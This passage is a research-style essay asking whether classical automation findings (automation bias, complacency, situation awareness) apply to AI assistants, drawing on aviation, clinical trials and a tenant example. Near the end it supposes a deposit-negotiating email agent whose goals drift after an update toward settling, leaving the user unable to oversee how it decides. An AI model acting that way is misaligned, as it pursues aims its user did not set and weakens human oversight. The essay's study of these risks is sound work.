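# Do classical automation frameworks apply to general-purpose AI assistants?

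## What the classical frameworks were built for

Human factors researchers study how people work with machines and how designers can make that work safer and easier. From the 1950s on, they studied pilots using autopilots, plant operators using process controllers, and crews responding to alarms. They developed theories about when people trust a machine too much, why they stop checking it, and how much of a job designers should give it. They based these theories on classical automation, meaning machines that carry out a defined function, usually under a trained operator. A general-purpose AI assistant is a conversational system that accepts requests on any subject. It is built on a large language model, a program that generates text using patterns learned from an enormous amount of it. Researchers disagree about how far the theories apply to such assistants.

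A pilot who wants to stay level on a recent Garmin flight deck presses a key marked ALT, and the flight control system holds the current altitude, to the nearest 10 feet. A green "ALT" on the display shows that the function is active. According to Garmin's instruction page *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026), the system also switches to altitude hold by itself when the aircraft is levelling off at an altitude the pilot selected earlier and comes within 50 feet of it. There is little more to know about the function, and if the aircraft drifts, the altimeter shows it.

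When a tenant asks a chatbot about a rent dispute with a landlord, the reply may cover the law, the tenant's chances or the wording of a letter, depending on the question. Ross (2026), in *AI & tenancy advice*, a post on an Australian tenants' advice site, explains that these tools appeal to tenants because they are always online, break down complicated material for people under pressure, and can feel like talking to a confident person. Tangermann, a journalist at the news site Futurism, reports that Lynn White, a Californian who was behind on rent and had lost a jury trial over her eviction, got the eviction notice overturned after using ChatGPT and the AI search platform Perplexity to find possible errors in the judge's procedural decisions and draft her responses to the court. Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, describes a client who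 came to a university housing clinic in Sussex with nine legal grounds and a case that AI had plainly helped to write. The issues were real and the structure was logical, but some of the advice was incomplete and some was subtly wrong. She needed the clinic to find out which parts were which, because nothing on her screen marked them.

### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate, and to what extent. Its four-stage model, which much of the later argument uses, sorts automation by the part of a person's mental and physical work that the machine takes over. The examples below come from Lee and Seppelt's handbook chapter, *Human Factors in Automation Design*.

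1. Information acquisition is sensing and picking out what matters. An alarm that draws the operator's attention to an abnormal reading does this.
2. Information analysis is working out what the readings mean. An electronic chart on a ship's bridge does it when it merges satellite and other navigation data into one plotted position.
3. Decision selection is choosing what to do, or suggesting it. A flight-planning program that proposes a route is an example.
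4. Action is carrying the choice out. Antilock brakes vary the brake pressure so that the wheels do not skid.

Within any one stage, the level of automation depends on how much of the function the machine performs and how much the person performs. For example, Lee and Seppelt treat a display that filters data as more autonomous than one that highlights likely targets, because filtering hides whatever the software classifies as irrelevant, while highlighting leaves all the data in view. The best-known ranking has ten levels, from fully manual to fully autonomous. Researchers also use the term "degree of automation" for a combined measure that rises with both the level and the stage.

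Generative AI automates all four stages at once, as Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) say in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. Altitude hold also automates all four, since it senses the altitude, compares it with the reference, works out a correction and moves the controls. An assistant differs in that it does this for whatever subject the user brings up, while altitude hold does it for a single number.

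Pak and colleagues also call the last stage "action specification". A chatbot that drafts a letter to a landlord has specified an action, but the tenant still has to send the letter. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools and limited human input, could also send it.

### The shared terms

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow from trust. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. Trust can also be specific to a function, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot to hold an altitude but not to fly an approach to landing.

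Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the automation did not flag it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot who leaves an altitude drift uncorrected because no alert sounded, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

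Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of what a system is doing and what will happen next. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost it when the ship's satellite positioning signal dropped out. The electronic chart kept plotting a position, but estimated it only from speed and heading. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours and discovered the error when the ship ran aground. Lee and Seppelt note that the crew had also missed lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water.

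The lumberjack effect is the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps more when the automation works and hurts more when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, illustrates it with a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. A more highly automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works, but leave them worse off when it gives a wrong position. The claim rests on a pooled analysis of 18 studies. The usual explanation is that people who do less of the work have less situation awareness, meaning they know less about the work's current state, so they are slower to recover.

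### What the theories assumed

Pak and colleagues argue that researchers established these effects with trained operators in bounded domains. That description can be divided into six conditions, and aviation, where much of the work began, meets them better than almost any other field.

An autopilot has a bounded function. A handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists the tasks it can take on: keep an altitude, climb or descend to one, turn to a heading and keep it, intercept a course, follow programmed waypoints, and fly an approach. Pilots must find out which of these their own aircraft offers. Flying also has a stable work domain, meaning the set of purposes, functions, and physical or social constraints within which people do a job.

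The classical frameworks were built for machines with modes, which are defined states that fix how a machine responds to a given input. Lee and Seppelt draw adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set gap behind the car in front, as a diagram with four main states: off, standby, speed control and following. The driver causes some changes between states by pressing a button or the brake pedal, and the system causes others, for instance when the car slows below about 20 miles an hour. A driver who does not know about the system's changes will be surprised by them, but the diagram is complete and the driver could learn it.

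A system with modes also gives the same output for the same input, so a pilot who has watched altitude hold work a hundred times in calm air has a good idea of how it will behave the next time. Most assistants choose each word partly at random, so a tenant who asks the same question twice may get different, even contradictory, answers.

The classical frameworks assume that somebody can check the result. Checking requires ground truth, an independent fact or standard for judging whether an output is right, and in the cockpit the instruments supply it within seconds. Automation bias makes no sense without this condition. As Jovchevski and colleagues point out, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction while the instruments contradict it shows automation bias, but a pilot who does the same with no contrary evidence available has simply had bad information. It is unclear which description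 fits the tenant. The correct law is public, but it is in statutes and at advice clinics rather than in the chat window, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as available.

The classical frameworks were built for trained operators. *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation* (Bender, Hayden and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with four flight instructors and seven trainees, so its findings are only a rough sketch. The instructors spent 5 to 10 hours on automation during the instrument flying course. They judged students by whether they could program the system, verify what it was doing, and justify using it at that moment. Six of the seven trainees said that when the automation gave them trouble, they disconnected it and flew by hand. The tenant has no good equivalent of this fallback, and often turned to the chatbot because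 they lacked the legal skill to do the work themselves.

Finally, the operator works within an organisation that sets rules for using the automation. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, recommends that airlines include a routine in their automation policies. In one version, the pilot flying confirms each input with the other pilot, activates it, monitors the mode display, and intervenes if necessary. But according to ICAO's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation*, which covers the automation policies of 16 air operators, the most common instruction was merely to use whichever level of automation best suits the flying. That instruction is useful mainly to crews that already understand what the automation is doing.

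| Condition | Classical automation | General-purpose AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded function | One job, or a short list of jobs | Any request the user can put into words |
| Defined modes | A limited set of states, usually on display | No list of states for the user to learn |
| Same output for the same input | Yes, within a mode | Often varies between attempts |
| Checkable result | Instruments or events soon expose most errors | Easy for a sum, hard for legal advice |
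| Trained operator | Courses, practice, often a licence | Anyone, with no training |
| Organisation around the operator | Colleagues, procedures, incident reports | Usually none in private use |

### Where the contrast is overdrawn

The table compares extremes, and many real systems lie between them. Many classical aids gave only a best guess. Alarms, for example, rely on noisy signals, so some of them will be false. Jovchevski and colleagues recall the US Army's Patriot missile system, which mistakenly fired on a British and an American aircraft in 2003. Three airmen died after operators acted on its threat classification. Human factors researchers have therefore long dealt with fallible, probabilistic machines, but they mostly did not have to deal with machines that give different answers to the same question. A detector that errs one time in twenty will normally make the same error if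 shown the same image again.

Not all users of automation were professionals. Antilock brakes and adaptive cruise control went to ordinary drivers, few of whom ever studied a state diagram. Even formal training could be outdated. Lee and Seppelt describe a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators in which 75% of the questions tested skills that newer equipment had automated. The people in the experiments were often not operators either. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled analysis had few studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and leave open how well the lumberjack effect holds there.

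A company can restrict a general-purpose language model to questions about its own refund rules and have it draw on a fixed set of documents. A law clinic can let only trained advisers use an assistant and have a solicitor review every letter. These restrictions restore several of the conditions the classical frameworks were built for without changing the underlying technology, so whether those conditions hold depends on the machine, user and workplace together.

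Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A chatbot clearly does some of that, so the dispute is about whether findings from one kind of automation transfer to another. Pak and colleagues emphasize most that generative AI breaks the old conditions all at once, and that nobody yet knows whether the classical effects then persist, grow stronger or turn into something else.

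### Assistants at the end of 2026

The question is a practical one simply because so many people use AI assistants, nearly a billion in mid-2026 according to Pak and colleagues. Most of them have never been taught when to rely on an assistant, and no instructor has checked whether they can verify its output.

Many assistants can now also act as agents, spending hours on a job such as building software while the user sees little besides the finished product. This moves the user some way towards what human factors researchers call supervisory control, in which a person directs an automated process by planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning, without operating it directly. Pilots and plant operators have worked this way for decades, but with instruments designed for the purpose.

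AI assistants still perform unevenly. The same system may solve a problem that defeats specialists and then make a mistake on a request that looks much easier to the user. This makes trust hard to calibrate, because success at one task is a poor guide to the next. The limits also change as developers release new versions. A pilot who learns what altitude hold does can keep that knowledge for as long as the equipment stays the same, but a tenant who has worked out which questions about deposits a chatbot gets wrong may have to start again after the next update.

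## The case that the old findings carry over

Some researchers expect the classical effects to appear with assistants, even though an assistant has no modes, its limits shift with each update, and most of its users have no training. They attribute the effects to people rather than autopilots, because people have limited attention, avoid effort where they can, and check less when checking keeps turning up nothing. On this view, any machine that is usually right should produce the same effects, whether it holds an altitude or drafts a letter.

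Simple arithmetic shows that the more accurate an assistant is, the more checking it takes to find each mistake. Suppose a tenant takes ten minutes to check a chatbot's reply against the law and never misses a mistake. If one reply in ten is wrong, she spends an average of 100 minutes checking for each mistake she finds. If one in a hundred is wrong, she spends nearly 17 hours. Few people would keep that up, and fewer would as the assistant improved. The same arithmetic applies to an alarm or a navigation aid.

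Most of the conditions in the older studies that assistant users lack can be seen as safeguards. Pilots had instruments, colleagues and instructors to keep them in check, and they still relied on automation too much at times. Assistant users with none of that help should, if anything, do worse.

### How attention drifts away from a reliable machine

The standard account of the process is by Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly studied complacency, which is checking a machine too little, separately from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on both and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

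The process starts when an operator has too many tasks to attend fully to all of them, such as steering by hand, managing the fuel and overseeing an automated engine monitor. The operator favors the manual tasks, because neglecting them causes immediate problems and neglecting the automated one seems not to. How far attention shifts depends on the machine's reliability, the amount of other work, and how readily the operator trusts machines.

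The operator then monitors less well, either checking the raw readings less often or looking at them without taking them in. Some participants in these experiments called up readings that contradicted the machine's diagnosis and followed the diagnosis anyway.

For a long time the machine is right, so skipping checks does no harm, and the operator learns from each uneventful hour that checking was unnecessary. When the machine fails, the operator no longer has the information that would expose the failure, and makes an omission or commission error. If they notice the failure, their trust drops and they start checking again, at least for a while.

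Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This greatly strengthens the case for transfer, because if expertise does not remove the effects, it matters less that the tenant is not a pilot.

They also found that complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention, which limits the case. The attentional account therefore gives more reason to expect complacency from a solicitor who reviews forty AI-drafted letters between phone calls than from a tenant with one chat window open and a free evening. The tenant may still skip the check, but more likely because it is tedious or because she does not know how to do it.

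### The automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, whose work on situation awareness is widely used in the field, argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the old findings carry over to AI. The title refers to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which pointed out that automation leaves people with a harder and more crucial job, because they need more skill to oversee the machine while they lose the practice that maintains that skill.

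Endsley's automation conundrum, which she first set out in 2017, is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. By more automation she means automation that covers more functions, runs for longer, works at a higher level or handles longer sequences of tasks. It is a conundrum because improving the automation makes failures rarer but leaves operators less ready to handle them. Endsley cites a study that counted 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly.

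She extends this to AI because the difficulty lies in the person's role. People who have to correct a system's shortcomings face the same difficulty whether programmers wrote its rules or a learning algorithm found them in data. She also thinks that AI adds new difficulties. Users cannot see what a learned system bases its answer on, and the system may change without their noticing. They also tend to start from its recommendation and then gather information to confirm or reject it, so a wrong recommendation biases their check of it.

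People are poor judges of their own awareness as well. Endsley reports a pooled analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their situation awareness barely matched objective measures of it. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, and 45% reported more complacency. Autopilot can have both effects at different moments of a drive, but drivers who cannot tell which is happening do not know when to pay closer attention.

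Parts of the paper are out of date. Endsley had the ChatGPT of early 2023 in mind when she argued that AI was "still not that intelligent", and assistants have improved greatly since. That improvement does not weaken the conundrum, which concerns machines that work well.

A more serious difficulty is that the conundrum assumes somebody could take over. The tenant has no legal skill to fall back on or to lose. The conundrum therefore fits professionals better, and some evidence suggests that they do lose skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. That study concerned AI-assisted diagnosis, not chatbots.

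### Four causes of lost time

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) asked why some people work no faster with generative AI, and matched the complaints in recent user studies with problems that human factors researchers had recorded decades earlier. (One of the team, Abigail Sellen, has also worked with Eric Horvitz to draw lessons for AI copilots from aviation.) Most of their evidence concerns programmers, many of them using early versions of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggested code while they typed. They name four causes for the lack of productivity gains.

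With AI assistants, as with earlier automation, the user's job shifts from producing work to evaluating it. When automation began to detect air traffic near the aircraft, pilots' workload shifted to supervising the automation rather than falling. Programmers failed to finish their tasks more often with Copilot than with ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. The researchers attributed this to the time it took to work out whether the generated code was correct.

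Automation can also rearrange the work in unhelpful ways, for instance by removing feedback. Paper-mill operators who moved from the plant floor to control rooms lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. Programmers who get code from an assistant instead of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, miss the discussions where people explain and compare solutions.

Interruptions also take up time. Long code suggestions broke the concentration of programmers who already knew what they wanted to write, and programmers had often stopped to read the suggestions they rejected. The evidence from classical automation is thin here, since Simkute and colleagues rely mainly on research into interruptions in general.

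Finally, automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. An autopilot reduces pilots' workload in straight flight, when they have little to do, but it can add to their workload during landing, when they have to reprogram it while running the landing procedures and handling communication. The coding assistant Copilot was good at short, repetitive pieces of code, but in one study it led to more failures on medium and hard tasks.

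The resemblances are real, but the team was looking for them, and a list of matches cannot show how many classical problems did not reappear. The tools have also changed. Current models can do many of the programming tasks that the early Copilot could not, and a tool that delivers a finished program does not interrupt users while they are typing a line. The shift to evaluation has probably grown, because the user of such a tool has little else to do.

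### What happens when the advice is wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the heading "Automation bias persists with new AI tools" in its section on human autonomy. The text under that heading makes a more qualified claim, that people show the bias "in some contexts" and that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

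Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. This is good evidence for the argument's claim about effort. The report also includes a study in which a writing chatbot shifted users' opinions towards its own suggestions. That looks more like persuasion, since an opinion has no correct answer for the user to overlook.

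The closest thing to a classical automation experiment with a chatbot is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

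Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the averages also include people who never saw the errors.

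However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. Good advice should raise scores, so some of the gap comes from help that the second group did not get, and the trial cannot separate this from harm done by the errors. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether the training helped.

One study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) did include people without AI. The researchers gave 310 Americans six questions that they could decline to answer, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with the option of consulting actual answers from a language model. Across the paper's studies, people with AI advice were less willing to say that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This fits the idea that a ready answer discourages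 people from looking for missing information. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who have consulted a source reasonably feel better informed and cannot tell that this source is wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant they built that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No physicians reconsidered their answers without CORA, so some of the gain may come from answering a second time.

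In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%). Chanda and colleagues say this is not automation bias, which they think would push the figure close to zero. That standard is too strict, because classical researchers never required people to follow the machine every time. Giving up a correct answer in about a third of such cases is a substantial rate of commission errors.

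There is at least one counterexample outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care, in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these physicians' clinical notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot. The investigators also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, and took this as compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. But they did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments. If the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, the notes would look alike whether the physicians copied the chatbot or reached their own conclusions.

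### The same outcome from a different cause

These experiments mostly show that people do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, and sometimes drop a correct answer for a wrong one. That is not enough to establish that the old findings carry over, because a person can follow wrong advice without any lapse of attention. In the registration of the Qazi trial, *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers described automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions, which specifies the outcome but not its cause. Their scores cannot show whether a physician skimmed the patient's details or read them closely and found ChatGPT's reasoning convincing.

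Reasonable deference is one alternative. A physician who is unsure and knows the assistant is usually right should give its answer some weight, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. The tenant who stops checking when each error takes her 17 hours to find may also be making a sensible choice.

Chatbots can also persuade. An altitude readout offers no reasons, whereas a chatbot can give a paragraph of them, with references. The CORA study has the most informative evidence on this. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been readier to see support. But they had just examined each citation, as instructed, so simply not looking cannot explain the result. Either they looked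 without taking the evidence in, which Parasuraman and Manzey allow for, or they took in evidence that misled them.

Better experiments could tell these causes apart. Researchers could log what people check, such as whether they open a source or reread the patient's details, just as they logged which readings operators called up. If attention is the cause, people who accept wrong answers will have checked less. Researchers could also give half the participants a second task. Complacency depends on competing work, so the extra task should make people accept more wrong answers. If both groups accept just as many, competition for attention is not the explanation.

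A machine's track record should matter as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. The opening run of correct suggestions resembles the conditions under which operators learn to stop checking. But the study cannot show that this run caused the drop, because it had no comparison group whose system made mistakes from the start.

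The best test would be to have people read the assistant's reasoning more slowly. They should catch more errors if the problem is inattention, but may catch no more, or even fewer, if the reasoning is persuading them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which deliberate thinking counteracted mental shortcuts such as fixing on the first suggestion, which favours inattention as the explanation. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, and fluent language is the most obvious difference between a chatbot and the machines in the classical experiments.

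## The case that AI assistants fall outside the old conditions

In a 2026 commentary in *Ergonomics*, Pak and colleagues think it is too early to assume that the classical effects carry over to assistants. They accept that earlier research established those effects, including the lumberjack effect, but question how far the evidence extends. Generative AI differs from the automation in the old studies in four ways: it automates all four stages at once, has untrained users, accepts requests on any subject, and operates at the scale of whole populations.

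Their position is that the old findings are untested for AI assistants, not that they are wrong. Similarly, an engineer who has tested a bridge up to 40 tonnes can decline to vouch for it at 60 without predicting that it will collapse.

### How a law can fail outside its range

The argument relies on scope conditions, the circumstances that have to hold for a finding to apply. Researchers often cannot tell what a finding's scope conditions are, because everything they measured met them. Suppose a researcher measures water only between 10°C and 90°C and concludes that it always shrinks as it cools. Water expands as it cools below about 4°C, but no measurement in her range would show this.

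Other laws weaken or stop holding instead of reversing. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is heavy enough to deform it permanently.

Predicting what happens when several conditions change at once is harder. Four conditions, each either kept or broken, make 16 combinations. On Pak and colleagues' account, the classical studies all fall in the one where every condition holds (though many of the people in the experiments were not working operators), and a tenant using a chatbot at home falls in the one where none does. Researchers could break each condition separately and add up the four changes they saw, but the sum would predict the tenant's case only if the effect of breaking one condition did not depend on which others were broken. The conditions could interact in 11 ways: six pairs, four groups of three, and all four together.

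Some AI assistants very probably fall outside the old conditions. In an invented example, a solicitor working alone writes a letter to a landlord that scores 80 out of 100. With an assistant, she scores 90 when its advice is right and 50 when it is wrong. A tenant scores 30 alone, 80 with right advice and 25 with wrong advice. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowers the solicitor's score by 30 points and the tenant's by only 5. A researcher who measured that loss would conclude that the lumberjack effect nearly disappears in untrained users, even though the tenant's letter is much worse than the solicitor's when the advice is wrong.

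Whether a user counts as trained also depends on the subject of the request. The solicitor is trained for a question about rent arrears but not for one about her medication. Because an assistant accepts any request, it makes little sense to vary users' training without also specifying what the request is about.

### Which way each condition could push

*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a paper on how to teach software engineers to work with AI agents, says the four-stage model predicts the greatest burden on the supervisor when all four stages are highly automated. If the lumberjack effect keeps growing with the degree of automation, it should be near its largest in that case. However, users can read and change a chatbot's draft before anything happens, and reading it may restore some of the awareness that the automation took away.

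Experiments have mostly varied one kind of automation at a time. catlab, the Clemson University laboratory where Pak works, summarises an experiment by Textor and colleagues (2026) in its *lab news*. Participants did a targeting task by hand, with automation that supplied information, or with automation that supplied decisions. Decision automation eased the load on working memory only when it was reliable, and people with better control of their attention performed better at every level of automation. Textor and colleagues caution that their automation was relatively constrained and that more flexible systems might give different results.

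Lack of training could either increase or reduce the risks of automation. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of a workshop with 56 participants, describes a study of students who used AI to find faults in machine-learning code. Those who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and did better. Those who did not asked vaguer questions, and the AI led them down unproductive paths. This suggests that beginners will be worse than operators at noticing a bad answer, but they also have less skill to lose. The paper adds that long experience can make experts rigid, so experts may not always know best what to hand over.

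An assistant's unrestricted range of subjects could worsen overtrust, because a user who has had fifty good recipes from a chatbot may then trust it on legal questions. It could also weaken complacency. Operators in the classical experiments became complacent while repeating the same few tasks, and someone who goes from a recipe to a rent dispute to a school essay may never settle into such a routine. For some requests the effect might differ in kind, because a party plan can be mediocre without containing anything an experimenter could score as a failure.

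Scale is different because the number of other users does not obviously change how one person thinks. By July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT and sent it 2.6 billion messages a day, according to research reported by the Harvard Gazette (2025). If one message in a million led someone to act on a harmful error, there would be 2,600 cases a day, even if every user were as careful as a pilot. A few companies also supply most of the assistants, so one misreading of the deposit rules can reach many tenants, whereas a solicitor's misreading reaches her own clients. Scale may still affect individuals indirectly, for instance if people trust a tool more because everyone around them uses it.

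### Accounts centred on the user's own judgement

Some researchers want more than new experiments. *Ergonomics and human factors*, a reply to commentators on the state of the discipline, argues that human factors science lags behind AI, is in decline and "remains entrenched in past-century achievements". This criticism does not identify a replacement for the old theories. The most developed proposal concerns metacognition, a person's thinking about their own thinking. It includes monitoring, such as noticing that one has not understood something, and control, such as deciding to look it up.

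A pilot who presses ALT has little to work out, because the designers already decided what the key does. The tenant using an AI assistant has to work out what she wants, split it into questions, put them into words and judge the replies, including whether she knows enough to judge them. Lev Tankelevitch of Microsoft and others argued in 2024 that demands like these explain many of the difficulties people have with generative AI. They suggested that designers build support for metacognition into the tools and make them easier to understand and customise.

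Researchers had found by the 1990s that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. The newer claim is that using an AI assistant also changes the user's self-confidence, and so affects how the user makes that comparison.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat and a dinner party. In the first experiment, 200 Americans could choose to see advice from ChatGPT, from which the researchers had deleted one key planning step. Those who chose to see it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned who among 300 people got the advice, and seeing it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. People who chose to take or rely on the advice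 wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

The missing information is an ordinary omission error, so it does little to support the case for a new theory. The rise in self-confidence is more interesting, but it may not be a mistake, since someone who has just submitted a fuller plan has some reason to feel more confident in it.

Even experts can clearly misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* cites a randomised study in which experienced developers, working with early-2025 tools on large, mature programs, were slower with AI but thought they had been faster. Their forecasts differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is probably out of date. Developers may still misjudge the time they save, because faster tools do not by themselves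 make people better at estimating it.

Self-assessment also determines whether people ask for help at all. In another catlab study, 398 students answered 30 quiz questions and chose each time whether to answer alone, consult a chatbot or rely on an AI-generated answer. They sought help mainly when they felt they did not know the topic. This is sensible if they judge their knowledge accurately, but a tenant who is wrongly sure that she understands notice periods will not ask, so a better chatbot cannot help her.

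*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links heavy or unreflective AI use to small to moderate declines in people's awareness and judgement of their own thinking, and finds that novices are especially likely to accept a fluent answer without checking it. But Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that most work on handing mental effort over to AI is theoretical or correlational. The link may arise because people who are poor at judging their own thinking use AI more.

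In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. Everyone was then tested without AI. Between exercises, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their skills. Others earned points for doing more of the work themselves: 10 for a correct answer with no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. Some got both the feedback and the points.

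The feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on the test (odds ratio 1.51). For a learner who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of each, the chance of requesting complete answers would fall to 32% and the chance of success would rise to 60%. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

This result is encouraging for designers of assistants, particularly because training and instructions had failed to prevent automation bias in the classical studies. It is weaker as support for the metacognitive theory. The two preregistered outcomes were requests for complete answers and performance on the test, and neither measures how accurately people judge themselves. The feedback may have improved people's judgement of themselves, or it may have worked as a reminder or by making them feel watched.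 In addition, the experiment was about people who ask for too much correct help, which is a different problem from believing a wrong answer.

### Situation awareness when the system changes

A second proposal starts from situation awareness and keeps more of the old theory. Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving relevant signs, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Team situation awareness extends this to people who depend on one another. Members of a good team have compatible pictures of the task, and when their pictures diverge, they talk, notice the difference and correct it. According to the theory, a team's shared picture should therefore improve as its members work together.

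Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that this expectation may fail when one member of the team is an AI agent. They name three sources of uncertainty. An agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes, so nobody can fully specify its course in advance. Its explanations and summaries may read well without being supported by good evidence. The agent may also change between jobs, because the developer updates the model, the company changes the agent's instructions or tools, or the agent's memory of the user grows.

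Suppose the tenant gives an agent access to her email and tells it to recover her deposit. Over three weeks it writes to the landlord, reads the replies and adjusts its approach. In the second week an update makes it more likely to settle. Each message she checks is polite and sensible, and she and the agent agree about the facts. But she still expects it to hold out for the full amount, while it is now aiming for a quick compromise.

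Lou and colleagues think the three levels still describe what the tenant needs to know. They propose that researchers measure "projection congruence" at the third level, which is the degree to which person and agent expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. Her problem is poor projection congruence. They call the accompanying loss of control "oversight decoupling", in which a person is aware of the state of the task but no longer effectively oversees how the system decides.

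They expect some remedies to backfire. A correction the tenant made in the first week may no longer apply after the update. If the agent learns from her reactions, which depend on what it has already shown her, the two can also increasingly agree on a wrong picture. They advise giving people set points at which to take back control, for instance before the agent makes an irreversible commitment.

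The argument is entirely conceptual, and Lou and colleagues present much of it as research questions. It is strongest on updates, which do change how assistants behave in ways users may not notice. The case for a new theory depends heavily on how often an agent's goals drift during ordinary work, which is less clear. Adaptive cruise control also changes its behavior without being asked, but the older theory still applies because the driver can learn all of its states.

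The proposal can at least be tested against the old theory. Researchers could have people work with the same agent for several weeks and regularly ask them to predict what it will do next. Under the old theory, their predictions should become more accurate. If Lou and colleagues are right, accuracy could stall or fall, especially after an update, even while people report that they and the agent understand each other well.

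### Does a new situation need a new psychology?

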